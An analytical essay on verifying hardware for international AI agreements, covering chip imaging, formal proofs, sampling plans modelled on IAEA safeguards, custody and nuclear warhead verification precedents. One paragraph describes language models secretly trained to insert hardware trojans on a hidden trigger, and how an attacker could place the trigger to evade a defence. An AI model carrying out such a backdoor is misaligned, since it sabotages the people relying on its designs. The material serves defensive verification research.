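The best X-ray pictures come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes a three-dimensional map of a 16 nm chip made at the Swiss Light Source synchrotron. The points in the map were about 27 nm apart, and earlier work had reached a resolution of 19 nm. Even after 2,000 separate scans, the picture remained ambiguous in the vertical direction,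 which makes it harder to tell the layers apart. A treaty body would also struggle to scan every chip in a data centre this way.

X-ray machines that fit in an ordinary laboratory are much less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that commercial ones typically resolve details of between 300 nm and 1,000 nm. The paper also describes imaging 160 nm features in a chip, in far less than the 240 hours the same region had taken with the team's previous detector. A resolution of 160 nm may be good enough to check the thick wires near the top of a chip, but it is too coarse for the vias inside a modern cell.

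Infrared imaging is cheaper, and because infrared light passes through silicon, inspectors can look at the cells from the back of the chip. But the light's long wavelength blurs the image. *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging* (Adato, Uyar and colleagues, 2016) estimates that an ordinary lens resolves about 750 nm, and that special lenses pressed against the chip resolve 100 to 150 nm.

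One proposed way round this limit is an instrument that measures how a whole cell reflects light of different wavelengths and polarisations, without needing to see the cell's wires. Each type of cell has its own pattern of reflections, so five measurements may be enough to identify it. The instrument could scan a chip of one square centimetre in two or three minutes.

In computer simulations with six types of cell at 45 nm, the method identified nearly 90% of cells correctly. That is impressive for such a blurred picture, but not nearly accurate enough to certify a chip. With a 10% error rate, the method would misidentify almost 150,000 cells on a chip as large as the 28 nm one in the 2023 study. It might still help a laboratory compare unopened chips with one it has already taken apart, since a chip that reflects light differently would deserve a closer look.

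Electrical tests, such as measuring a chip's power draw, can also cover every chip. Dorschel and colleagues recommend them as a routine check because they are cheap. But small differences between honest chips can hide a trojan's effect, especially while the trojan is dormant.

### A faithful copy of a dishonest design

If someone hid a backdoor in the reference layout, a treaty chip that matches the layout also contains the backdoor. A laboratory comparing the two would find no difference, so better microscopes cannot settle a dispute about the design itself, like the one over the H20.

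States could begin by letting many people read the design. Baker and colleagues call for open-source hardware designs for basic security functions, such as ensuring that a chip starts up only with approved software, and want experts to vet them heavily before AI chip companies adopt them. Experts from any country could then look for hidden functions. However, people have suspected sabotage even in published standards such as DES.

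Reviewers also have to work out why the designers built something the way they did. This is particularly hard with designs from current AI tools, which come without a record of the decisions behind them. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) proposes a way to keep such a record. An AI model turns a statement of what the circuit must do into a design through a series of small decisions. Ordinary software checks each decision mathematically before the model makes the next one. A reviewer can then trace each line of the final code back to the decision that produced it. This would make it easier for each side to justify its design choices to the other, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

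Reading the code is not enough if design software can add a trojan later. One response is to search the resulting circuit. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) found that trojans written into design code leave recognisable patterns in the network of cells that the software produces. The researchers could locate these trojans without a trusted chip for comparison, which helps when neither side accepts the other's chips. However, a search for known patterns is much better at finding familiar kinds of trojan than a new one that a state has designed to avoid those patterns.

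Engineers can instead try to show that the manufactured circuit is logically the same as the agreed design. They reconstruct the network of cells from the pictures and use software to compare its behaviour with the agreed design's. Electronic Device Failure Analysis calls this a good method for medium-sized designs but warns that it works poorly on large ones, which is another reason to keep a treaty chip small.

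### Proving what a design does

Formal verification offers the strongest evidence about a design because a proof covers every possible input, including the rare combination that might trigger a trojan, while an ordinary test covers only the inputs someone tries.

Ordinary tests can miss many faults that formal verification catches. According to the same 2026 paper on stepwise design, 44.2% of AI-generated designs that passed every test in one benchmark then failed formal verification. Those faults were presumably accidental, and tests that miss so many accidental faults are unlikely to catch one that someone has deliberately hidden.

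Formal verification has long been too laborious for complicated processors, but AI is changing that. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (Lee and Kang, 2026) presents the first complete proof of its kind for a design with several cores that each execute instructions out of order to save time. AI agents wrote most of the proof, and a program called Rocq checked it.

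Lee and Kang's specification describes a much simpler machine that handles one instruction after another. They proved that the simple machine could have done whatever the real design does. The proof has two main parts. The first shows that a single fast core never does anything a simple core could not do. The second shows that several simple cores sharing a memory follow the published rules for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The result holds for any program and any number of cores.

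This approach is useful to rival states mainly because nobody has to trust the AI. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the same division of labour across the field. AI models suggest proofs, or facts about a circuit that would make something easier to prove, and conventional software checks whether the suggestions are correct. An American model could write a proof about a treaty chip, and China could check it with its own copy of the software. A bad suggestion would waste time, but the software would still reject any proof of a false statement.

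States should be more careful about letting AI write the chip's code. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) deals with models secretly trained to insert a trojan whenever a request contains a certain trigger. Such attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average in the paper's experiments, and a defence brought this below 2%. The defence assumes that attackers will hide the trigger in the parts of a request that do not describe what the circuit should do. A state that knew this could try to put the trigger somewhere else. Formal verification examines the finished code, so it does not depend on guessing where the trigger is.

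Proofs also have gaps. Lee and Kang left out caches, the small, fast memories that every modern processor needs, and several common techniques for making a core faster. They also tested the final hardware code instead of extending the proof to it. Their processor is far simpler than an AI chip, though it may be close to what a guarantee processor would need.

More basically, a proof covers only what the specification mentions. Lee and Kang's specification describes the messages that pass between the processor and the outside world, but not how much power the chip draws or how long each step takes. A malicious designer could use either to leak a key without invalidating the proof. To rule out such leaks, the states would have to add power and timing to the specification or look for the leaks with other tests.

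The specification can also be wrong. While extending theirs, Lee and Kang found that an AI agent had put certain memory operations in the wrong order, and they had to point it towards a better rule. Elsewhere, an agent found a mistake the humans had made. Lee and Kang also read roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand, because no proof could establish whether those lines described the right machine. Experts from two rival states would have to do the same for a treaty chip, but they could go through 500 lines together.

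## How far destroyed samples speak for the chips that are used

Even if the design is trustworthy and the laboratory misses nothing, inspectors can confirm only that the chips they destroyed match the reference layout, and the data centres run other chips. How much inspectors can infer about those chips from the destroyed ones depends mainly on how many chips a cheat has altered and on whether the sample could have included any of the altered ones. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because they cannot assay every drum, and their method for choosing a sample size also works for chips.

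### How many chips inspectors have to open

Suppose a run contains N chips, of which d are bad, and inspectors open n chips chosen at random. Any particular bad chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. If the inspectors will accept a probability b of missing every bad chip, they set the two equal and solve for n:

n = N × (1 − b<sup>1/d</sup>)

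The IAEA derives the same formula in a statistical manual for planning inspections and tells inspectors to round the result up. The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, because when one bad item is left out of the sample, the next is slightly more likely to be in it. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the excess is never more than three items in the cases that matter for nuclear safeguards.

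The agency sets d to the smallest number of items that a thief would have to falsify. In one of the manual's examples, a plant stores 360 containers of mixed plutonium and uranium powder, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty about 21 of them. Inspectors who test 48 containers have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was emptied.

The table applies the formula to a run of 10,000 treaty chips, again with a 95% chance of detection, and assumes that the laboratory recognises every bad chip it opens. The last column assumes 16 days per chip, the earlier estimate for photographing the cells of a small 28 nm processor with one microscope.

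| Bad chips in the run | Chips to destroy | Time with one microscope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | more than 400 years |
| 10 | about 2,589 | about 113 years |
| 100 | about 295 | about 13 years |
| 500 | about 60 | about 2.6 years |
| all 10,000 | 1 | 16 days |

The short formula gives three samples for the last row, but one is enough if every chip is bad. The manual covers this case with a rule that a sample never needs to be larger than the number of good items plus one.

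A treaty body with a few microscopes could examine the samples in the bottom two rows, and with a few dozen it could examine 295 chips in several months. Tampering in support of secret training would probably fall in this range. If a cheat needed 2,000 tampered chips out of the 10,000 for a training run, 15 samples would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

If only one chip is bad, sampling is impractical. Inspectors would destroy 9,500 chips to supply a data centre with 500, and at that rate a state that wanted 10,000 usable chips would have to make 200,000. If a cheat has altered one chip at random, opening other chips and finding them clean does not make a given survivor less likely to be the altered one. The inspectors gain only because they have probably destroyed the bad chip.

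The small random sample that Scher and Thiergart propose is therefore a reasonable check for tampering that affects a large share of a production run, but it is very unlikely to catch a single altered chip.

### When the laboratory misses a bad chip

Suppose the laboratory recognises a bad chip only half the time because dust or damage can hide the change. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are bad and inspectors open 295, each bad chip has a 2.95% chance of being in the sample but only half that chance of being detected. The probability of catching at least one falls from 95% to about 77%. Inspectors can restore it to about 95% by opening twice as many chips, about 590.

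More samples help here because the misses are random. Suppose instead that the laboratory always recognises half of the possible kinds of change and never recognises the other half. If the cheat picks a kind at random, testing 295 samples would detect the change with a probability of about 47%. Opening all 10,000 chips would raise this only to 50%, and a competent cheat would try to pick a kind that the laboratory misses.

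The lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found are a blind spot of this sort. If two cells have identical patterns in the laboratory's pictures, the laboratory will miss a swap between them even if it examines 295 chips. It will also miss altered doping unless it uses a method that shows doping.

Nuclear inspectors plan explicitly for what their instruments can miss. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) compares three instruments for checking used fuel under water. The fastest takes an experienced inspector about three seconds per fuel assembly, but it detects a theft only if all the fuel rods are gone. A camera system takes about a minute and detects when 30% of the rods are missing. The most sensitive instrument can detect a single missing rod, but it needs about seven minutes, including the time to move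 the assembly into place.

One of their sampling plans covers a pond with 2,500 assemblies of 96 rods each. Inspectors check 100 assemblies, 25 of them with the most sensitive instrument. A thief who takes 28 rods from each of 14 assemblies gets a bomb's worth of plutonium and stays just below the camera's threshold. Only the 25 sensitive checks can reveal this theft, and they have about a 13% chance of doing so. Using the most sensitive instrument on all 100 assemblies would raise the chance to about 44%.

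A treaty laboratory would have to make the same kind of trade-off. It might photograph the cells of 295 chips from the back, all the layers of 60 of those chips, and the doping of only 10. If 100 chips were bad, this plan would have a 95% chance of photographing an altered cell, about a 45% chance of photographing a change in the upper wiring, and about a 10% chance of photographing altered doping. A cheat who knows the plan will alter the doping, so the treaty body should judge the plan by the 10% figure.

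Some ways of speeding up the laboratory's work also make the sample less likely to reveal tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest opening as many copies of a chip as it has layers, which can be up to 100, and stripping each copy down to a different layer so that microscopes could photograph all the layers at once. This works well for uniform tampering, because every copy contains the change. With selective tampering, however, the copies differ, and the laboratory would miss a chip altered in one layer unless it happened to photograph that layer of that chip.

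### Eight openings a year

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how likely inspectors at Votkinsk were to find a banned missile by using their right to open eight missile canisters a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant shipped 50 missiles in a year and one was banned. Eight random openings would have an 8 in 50, or 16%, chance of finding it. If five were banned, the chance of finding at least one would be about 60%.

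Opening sixteen per cent of the missiles is a weak check on any single one, but the openings supplemented measuring and X-raying. They also destroyed nothing, so the Americans could have looked into all 50 if the Soviet Union had agreed. Opening a chip destroys it, so inspectors who opened every chip would leave none to install.

The quota had a weakness that a chip treaty can avoid. Missiles left the plant one at a time, and if the inspectors had used all eight openings by September, the plant's operators would have known that the inspectors could open no more canisters that treaty year. The inspectors had to keep at least one opening in reserve to keep deterring cheating. Chip inspectors can hold an entire run under seal and draw their sample from all of it at once.

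### How a cheat could alter only some of the chips

Uniform tampering is the easiest for a cheat to carry out, because the shared masks copy the change onto every chip in the run. It is also the easiest to catch, since a laboratory that can detect the change needs to examine only one chip. A cheat who expects inspectors will therefore prefer selective tampering, if it is possible.

One way to alter only some of the chips is to use a second set of masks for part of the run. The cheat would have to replace only the masks for the layers that differ, and a change in doping might need just one. But it is hard to alter only a few chips this way. In the run of 20 wafers imagined earlier, with 500 chips on each, a single wafer printed from the altered masks contains 500 bad chips. A random sample of 60 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors who take one chip from every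 wafer are certain to include one, and they destroy only 20 chips.

The printing machine exposes a wafer one small area at a time, so a foundry could try to change masks partway through, which could make the number of bad chips much smaller. It would still have to get the second mask past the resident inspectors.

A cheat might also hope to hide bad chips on wafers that inspectors sample lightly. The IAEA manual addresses the equivalent problem of a thief who steals from several kinds of nuclear material. If inspectors plan the sample for each material as though the whole theft came from it, the overall chance of missing the theft stays at the planned level however the thief divides it. For chips, this means sampling every wafer at the same rate. Taking 15 chips from each of the 20 wafers, or 300 in all, leaves at most a 5% chance of missing all of 100 bad chips, whether they are on one wafer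 or scattered over the whole run.

After chips leave the foundry, someone can tamper with them one at a time. A packaging plant could put a different die in the casing or add a second one beside it. Someone could also load different start-up code into a few chips. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious start-up code might hide itself when inspectors have the chip report what code it is running. The laboratory may therefore have to scan the memory that holds the code as well as the circuits.

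A stolen key is even harder to detect. Each treaty chip needs its own secret key to sign its reports, and anyone who copies the key while loading it can later forge those reports. The chip itself is still as the two states agreed, so opening it would not reveal the theft. Inspectors would have to prevent the copying, for example by requiring each chip to generate its own key internally and checking the circuit that does so.

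The remaining opportunity is to swap finished chips in a warehouse, on a lorry or in the data centre. The replacements could come from another foundry that inspectors have never visited. Swapping thousands of chips would take time and many helpers, but a single chip could be swapped quickly with little help, and the table shows that sampling is unlikely to find it.

### Why inspectors still have to count

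The sample-size formula works only if every chip has the same chance of being chosen. Inspectors cannot choose a chip that is missing from their list, so a plant that printed one extra wafer without recording it would have 500 chips that no sample could touch. To rule this out, inspectors need the kind of count that opponents of plant inspection consider beside the point. The dies have to balance:

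dies printed = dies shipped + dies destroyed in the laboratory + dies scrapped

A chip foundry's accounts should balance exactly, unlike a plutonium plant's. Suppose the foundry prints 10,000 dies, 1,200 fail their electrical tests and 295 go to the laboratory. That leaves 8,505 to ship. If only 8,504 leave, someone may have kept a genuine treaty chip, which would be useful for practising attacks. If 8,506 leave, at least one came from somewhere else.

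Scrap needs particular care because a cheat could label altered dies as defective to keep them out of the pool inspectors sample, then substitute them for good ones later. Inspectors could include the scrap in the draw, or watch the plant destroy it before any chips leave.

Even a perfect balance would miss a one-for-one swap, because the total stays the same. Inspectors also have to know which die is which. They could start by recording each die's position on its wafer, then maintain that record through cutting and packaging.

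Inspectors must also choose the sample after production. If the foundry knew in advance which dies were going to the laboratory, it could leave those dies untampered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could look at some chips midway through production. This could make the cells easier to photograph, since the foundry would not yet have added all the wiring that covers them. But the foundry could still alter the later steps, so inspectors would also need a sample of finished chips.

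*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the draw might work once the chips are in storage or in a data centre. Inspectors name a random set of chips by their unique identifiers, and the operator must give them access. The paper recommends short notice and random timing to leave less time for a cover-up. It proposes the method for detecting tampering with large numbers of chips, the case where the formula is most favourable.

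Two states that both intend to rely on the chips would each want to know that the other had not influenced which ones were sampled. They could choose the sample using the shared random numbers that Cankaya and colleagues propose for network messages.

### From the foundry to the rack

Testing a sample gives evidence only about the chips as they were on the day the sample was drawn. Nuclear inspectors face a similar limit when used fuel goes into dry storage casks, because they can hardly reach it afterwards. Krieger and colleagues explain that the IAEA requires a high probability of detecting any theft before the fuel goes in. Chip inspectors should likewise take their most thorough sample just before they seal the crates, because from then on they depend on custody.

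Seals are the oldest tool for this. The IAEA's 1985 booklet describes inspectors checking seals on the spot at set intervals and sending samples of the most common metal type to headquarters for examination. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls these seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. They are a precedent for protecting hardware that inspectors have already examined, but an intact seal on a crate shows only that nobody has opened the crate since it was sealed, not that the chips inside were good to begin with.

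The agency also accepts the serial number engraved on a fuel assembly as identification if the assembly is hard to take apart, but not if someone could easily open it and swap the rods. A number printed on a chip's casing calls for the same caution, since someone could put a different die inside.

A fingerprint in the silicon is better evidence of a chip's identity. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and a special circuit can use their tiny differences to produce responses that are hard to copy. Inspectors would record each chip's responses to a set of inputs at the foundry, then repeat some of those inputs in the data centre. A substitute should give the wrong responses. Inspectors would also need to check the wiring, because a cheat might keep the genuine chip nearby and have the substitute relay the inputs to it.

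Fingerprints cannot show that a chip was free of tampering when it was first fingerprinted. A chip with a trojan inserted at the foundry has as good a fingerprint as any other, so inspectors would keep recognising it as the same chip throughout its life without detecting the trojan.

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya doubts that technology alone can secure custody. Cankaya treats seals and fingerprints as helpful extra layers, but thinks complete assurance against a very capable state is unlikely in the near future, if it is ever possible. This is one reason Cankaya's design also relies on guarding the building, which seems right for treaty chips. A state willing to build a trojan into a processor could also study how to remove a seal undetected, and inspectors would not know how much progress it had made.

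Custody also has to continue after delivery. Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of randomly chosen AI chips from manufacture until the chips are retired and destroyed. They aim to prevent hidden data centres, but a treaty chip needs the same protection because someone could swap it during a repair years after installation, and a discarded chip may still contain a working key.

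Inspectors can rely less on custody by taking some of their samples from the racks. A chip pulled from a running data centre has been through packaging, transport and installation, so opening it tests all of those stages along with the foundry. If 100 of 10,000 installed chips are bad, opening 60 a year gives about a 45% chance of detection in the first year and about 95% over five years, assuming the opened chips are replaced with clean ones. That is 300 chips in total, about the same as the 295 inspectors would need to open at the start for a 95% chance.

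However, the discovery may come years too late. The owner also loses a working chip each time and would want to erase any secrets before handing it over. The two sides should agree beforehand on how to erase them while leaving the evidence intact. For devices in tamper-evident enclosures, Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample of the enclosures, which should not require destroying the chips inside.

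### How likely detection has to be

The 95% used so far is only a convention. In its 1985 booklet, the IAEA gives 90–95% as the detection probability for planning material accountancy, and says it chose its detection goals by technical and political judgement and consensus. Negotiators of a chip treaty could choose a lower figure, and inspectors would then destroy far fewer chips.

Cankaya offers one way to think about the choice, taken from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Their cheat wants to break the rules but has to stay hidden while doing so. In Cankaya's summary, such a cheat is deterred when

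probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it expects to gain from cheating, any detection probability above 10% is enough to deter it. When 100 of 10,000 chips are bad, inspectors need to open 11 to have a 10% chance of finding a bad one, and about 70 to have a 50% chance. A state that tampers with ten runs in a row, at a 10% risk of detection each time, has about a 65% chance of being caught at least once.

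Nobody knows what the other side stands to gain or lose. A government that expected a secret AI project to give it a decisive military advantage might accept even a 95% risk of exposure. Against such a government, inspections are useful only if they reveal the tampering early enough for other states to respond.

The detection probability may also be lower than the inspectors think. Cankaya points out that a state can rehearse its attack in secret on a copy of the verification system. For chips, the state could buy the same microscopes, try out different trojans and use one that its own analysts fail to find, in which case the sample size would be irrelevant. Inspectors could make rehearsal less useful by randomly choosing both the chips and the imaging method for each one.

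A mismatch between a chip and its layout may be a trojan, a speck of dust or an innocent adjustment by the foundry. Cankaya notes that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, while an agreement will quickly collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. Any agreed procedure for investigating alarms would therefore have to determine whether the cause was error or malice.

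The IAEA manual counts even one defect in the sample as a detection, and mentions checking every item in the group as a possible next step. Chip inspectors would destroy the whole run by doing that, but they could open a few more dies from the same wafer. An altered mask leaves the same change in every die it prints. A foundry would find it difficult to blame dust for such a change, because dust will not settle on the same cell in each die.

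A chip swapped in transit has no such neighbours. The accused state could blame the carrier or the laboratory, or suggest that the inspectors planted the chip. States should keep custody records even for journeys that seemed uneventful, because those records would be the best evidence of who had the opportunity to swap the chip. They should also let both sides watch the laboratory receive and open each sample.

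### When one bad chip is enough

If a cheater needs only one bad chip, accepting a lower chance of detection does not help much. Inspectors would have to destroy 5,000 of 10,000 chips for a 50% chance of finding it, and 1,000 for a 10% chance. The states would do better to design the system so that a cheater gains very little from one bad chip.

This looks feasible for false reports. If a report counts only when three treaty chips, assigned at random after installation, all agree, a single bad chip could block a report but not forge one. Even with 100 bad chips among 10,000, the chance that all three are bad is about one in a million for each report.

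Baker and colleagues consider a data centre that mixes honest and malicious chips. A malicious chip could exchange data without recording it, or send an honest chip instructions that never appear in the log. As a defence, each honest chip could check that the others hold a certificate signed by the inspecting state. This would exclude a smuggled chip without a certificate, but not a chip that passed inspection with a trojan inside, because that chip's certificate is genuine.

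Such designs raise the number of bad chips a cheat needs, which reduces the required sample size in a way that better microscopes would not. If a cheat needs 100 bad chips instead of one, the sample for a 95% chance of detection falls from 9,500 to about 295.

Extra chips can make secrets easier to steal. If three treaty chips each hold the key to a valuable model, a thief needs only one of them to be compromised. The states could split the key so that no chip ever holds all of it, but some chip still has to work with the model itself. For that chip, the best remaining protection is to control what leaves the building, so that a trojan can't send out what it steals.

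## What happened when nuclear inspectors needed electronics both sides could trust

Nuclear arms control researchers have been working on a version of the treaty-chip problem since the late 1980s. American and Russian treaties limited missiles and bombers, and inspectors counted warheads only indirectly, through the vehicles that carried them (Yan and Glaser, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2015). A treaty that limited the warheads themselves might require inspectors to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead before the owner dismantles it. They would need an instrument whose electronics both states trusted.

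### Why each side distrusts the instrument

A warhead's uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays. A detector can sort these by energy into a spectrum, which depends on the isotopes present, their amounts and their arrangement. The spectrum is good evidence of what is in a container, but it could help a rival work out the weapon's design. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) ask whether anyone can prove that an object is a nuclear weapon without revealing anything else about it.

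The state that owns the weapon, usually called the host, fears that the instrument will record or transmit the spectrum, while the inspector fears that it will give whatever answer the host wants. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who has worked on the problem for years, told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who builds the machine and controls the room can make it show a green light on demand.

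Specialists use **certification** to mean the host's checks that an instrument is safe to use near a weapon and does not leak secrets, and **authentication** to mean the inspector's checks that it works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. A treaty chip would need both, because one state fears leaks and the other fears false reports.

Each side's checks can undermine the other's. The host has to handle an instrument to certify it, perhaps with no inspector present. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this a prime opportunity for tampering. Under New START, a state that brought its own radiation detectors had to send them, or copies of them, to the host 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the detectors during an eight-hour examination while the inspector watched, and it stored them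 between inspections.

This worked because New START used the detectors only to count neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. To authenticate a detector, inspectors held a radioactive source near it and checked that the count rose. They did little or nothing to test its software for tampering. An instrument that confirms that a warhead is real would need much stricter checks, because it would handle secret data and the host would have more to gain by falsifying the result.

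### Turning a spectrum into a yes or no

Since the early 1990s, the usual answer to the host's fear has been an **information barrier**. The detector takes the full, sensitive measurement inside a closed system, a computer analyses it there, and the inspector sees only whether the object passed. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012), a review of the British research programme, reproduces a list of typical parts, including a "watchdog" that reacts if someone opens the enclosure, a one-way data link, and a deliberately simple display.

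The computer can decide in either of two ways. In the attribute approach, it checks whether the object has certain properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The two states have to negotiate the properties and thresholds beforehand, and a fake that contains enough plutonium might pass.

In the template approach, the computer compares the object with a template made from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. They might pick that warhead at random from a deployed missile while inspectors watch. The comparison takes minutes instead of hours and works with a simpler detector, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

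The best-known template device is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), built by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. According to Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, TRIS needs only 16 numbers from each spectrum. It grew out of a system that the American weapons plant Pantex has used since 1994 to identify plutonium warhead cores in their containers. Pantex had reason to trust its own machine, but a foreign inspector would not have.

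An information barrier protects the host's secrets by hiding the data an inspector would use to check the result. The inspector therefore has to trust the barrier, which again raises the question of what is inside its electronics.

### Building several copies and choosing at random

If the two states design the instrument together, each can study the circuit diagrams and the software before anyone builds it. That still leaves the possibility that someone alters a particular unit. Researchers have proposed a remedy that closely resembles the sampling of treaty chips:

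1. The states have several identical units made.
2. They choose at random which unit to use, so nobody can prepare that one in advance.
3. Each side takes some of the unused units to its own laboratory and dismantles them.

Vavrek and colleagues mention random selection and destructive testing of this kind as possible deterrents. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, give a version with numbers, taken from Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019). The inspecting state supplies n copies. The host destroys all but two while checking them, and the two states use the survivors interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that a malicious substitution escapes detection at

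p = 2 ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

The chance that the two surviving copies are exactly the two the supplier altered is 1 in 45 with ten copies and 1 in 190 with twenty. If the supplier alters only one copy, the chance that it survives is 2 in n, where n is the number of copies, or 1 in 5 with ten copies. The formula for two altered copies therefore understates the risk when cheating needs only one.

An inspector would most like to open the unit that measured the warhead, but that unit has held secret data, so the host has the strongest reason to keep it. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) give two conditions for a successful system, and no system has ever met both. The host must not object to measurements on secret objects, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which might require direct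 access to the equipment afterwards.

### Thirty years of prototypes

Kütt and Glaser review the main devices that researchers had built by 2019. Most teams said simplicity would help build trust, but few achieved it.

| Device | How it decides | Main processor | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Attributes | Intel 186 | Custom |
| AMS/IB | Attributes | Intel 386 and 486 | ROM-DOS and Windows |
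| TRIS | Template | 586-class | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway Initiative | Attributes | ATmega2560 | Custom |
| IBX | Template | Xilinx Zynq | Linux |
| IBX II | Template | MOS 6502 | Apple IIe's built-in software |

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States developed CIVET, one of the earliest information barriers. American researchers later built AMS/IB for the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for ways to verify weapons material. The system checked six attributes using a gamma-ray detector and a neutron detector. Four computers collected the data, and a fifth combined the results and handled interaction with the user. An inspector authenticating the system would have had to vouch for all five computers.

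When Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, their hosts would not let them examine classified weapon components and instead showed them a green light on a radiation detector. According to Glaser, in an account carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, one visitor joked that the test had proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. This was an authentication failure, because the Russians had no way to check whether the display was correct, though it may well have been.

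A successor to AMS/IB reduced the amount of equipment by using a single computer, but that computer ran a version of Windows XP, so anyone authenticating the system still had to consider a commercial operating system. The designers kept the barrier very simple, with an 8-bit microcontroller and their own software.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began the UK-Norway Initiative, the first project of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They built two prototypes. The first confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for weapons material. The second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, which helps distinguish weapons plutonium from other kinds.

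The two countries designed their own modules from parts anyone could buy and published the circuit diagrams and software. Outsiders could therefore study the design, as Aarne and Petrie want for treaty chips. But the second device relied on a modern microcontroller, and the circuit diagrams did not show what was inside any particular microcontroller.

Kütt and Glaser had run into the same problem. Their group's first device, the 2015 IBX, used open-source software on a compact commercial board. It was cheap and had few parts, but the processor and the board's circuit were proprietary.

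### A processor made before anyone foresaw its use

For their next device, IBX II, Kütt and Glaser chose the MOS 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s and used in early home computers and arcade machines. They used an Apple IIe from the early 1980s as an information barrier, adding one card to power a standard gamma-ray detector and another to turn its signals into numbers.

They had two reasons for thinking that rivals could trust such a processor. The processor is so limited that a secret function would be very hard to hide in it. Its designers also could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to plant a backdoor for that purpose.

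The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think that perhaps no other microprocessor is better understood at this level. The 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined had almost 350 times as many cells as the 6502 has transistors.

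The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate. It sorts them into 256 energy channels, then merges these into 12 broad bins. For each bin it compares the measured count M with the template's count T, and adds up the differences:

χ² = sum of (M − T)² ÷ T over the 12 bins

A large total means the object does not match. Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. The detector performed essentially as well as a modern system because its crystal, not the computer, limited performance. The program took up about 4,000 bytes, short enough for experts from both sides to read line by line.

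The experiment shows that a very old computer can do the job, but it used weak laboratory sources, and no hostile state tried to tamper with the machine. The processor's age also protects only against tampering by its original designers. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a state could put a new chip with an added function in an old-looking casing. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the processor with high-resolution X-rays or finding a way to confirm its age. The X-ray examination would again mean comparing the chip with a reference layout, which is much easier here because the 6502's features are so large.

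Inspectors also need to check the rest of the machine, including its memory and the converter that turns the detector's signals into numbers. Kowitt and colleagues object that vintage computers reduce the problem but don't remove it, because inspectors still have to authenticate programmable logic and stored software. Kütt and Glaser had partly anticipated this objection and were exploring whether punched cards could replace the electronic memory that holds the program and the template, so that people could see what was stored.

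### Doing without the processor

Other researchers have tried to keep secret data out of electronics altogether. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a neutron imaging method that can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. Its detectors contain no electronics.

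Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier with no digital logic in the measurement path. Their machine fires pulses of neutrons at the object and times their arrival at a detector two metres from the source assembly. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and uranium-235 absorbs many of those that arrive after about 56 microseconds.

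The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed periods, one for neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for neutrons that it doesn't. The inspector reads the two totals from a row of lights and divides the first by the second. Because the ratio might still reveal something about the object, a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam. The foil stays the same for the genuine object and the one under test, so the inspector can compare their ratios without learning what either would be if the foil were removed.

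The ratio was 0.372 with highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and 0.482 with depleted uranium as the fake. The difference was about six times the measurement uncertainty, far too large to be due to chance.

The circuit has about 500 parts, each around a centimetre across, and inspectors can X-ray them, test them individually or cut them open. Only 15 of these parts handle the detector's raw signal. Many are among the most common components on the market, which would make it harder for a cheater to supply altered ones.

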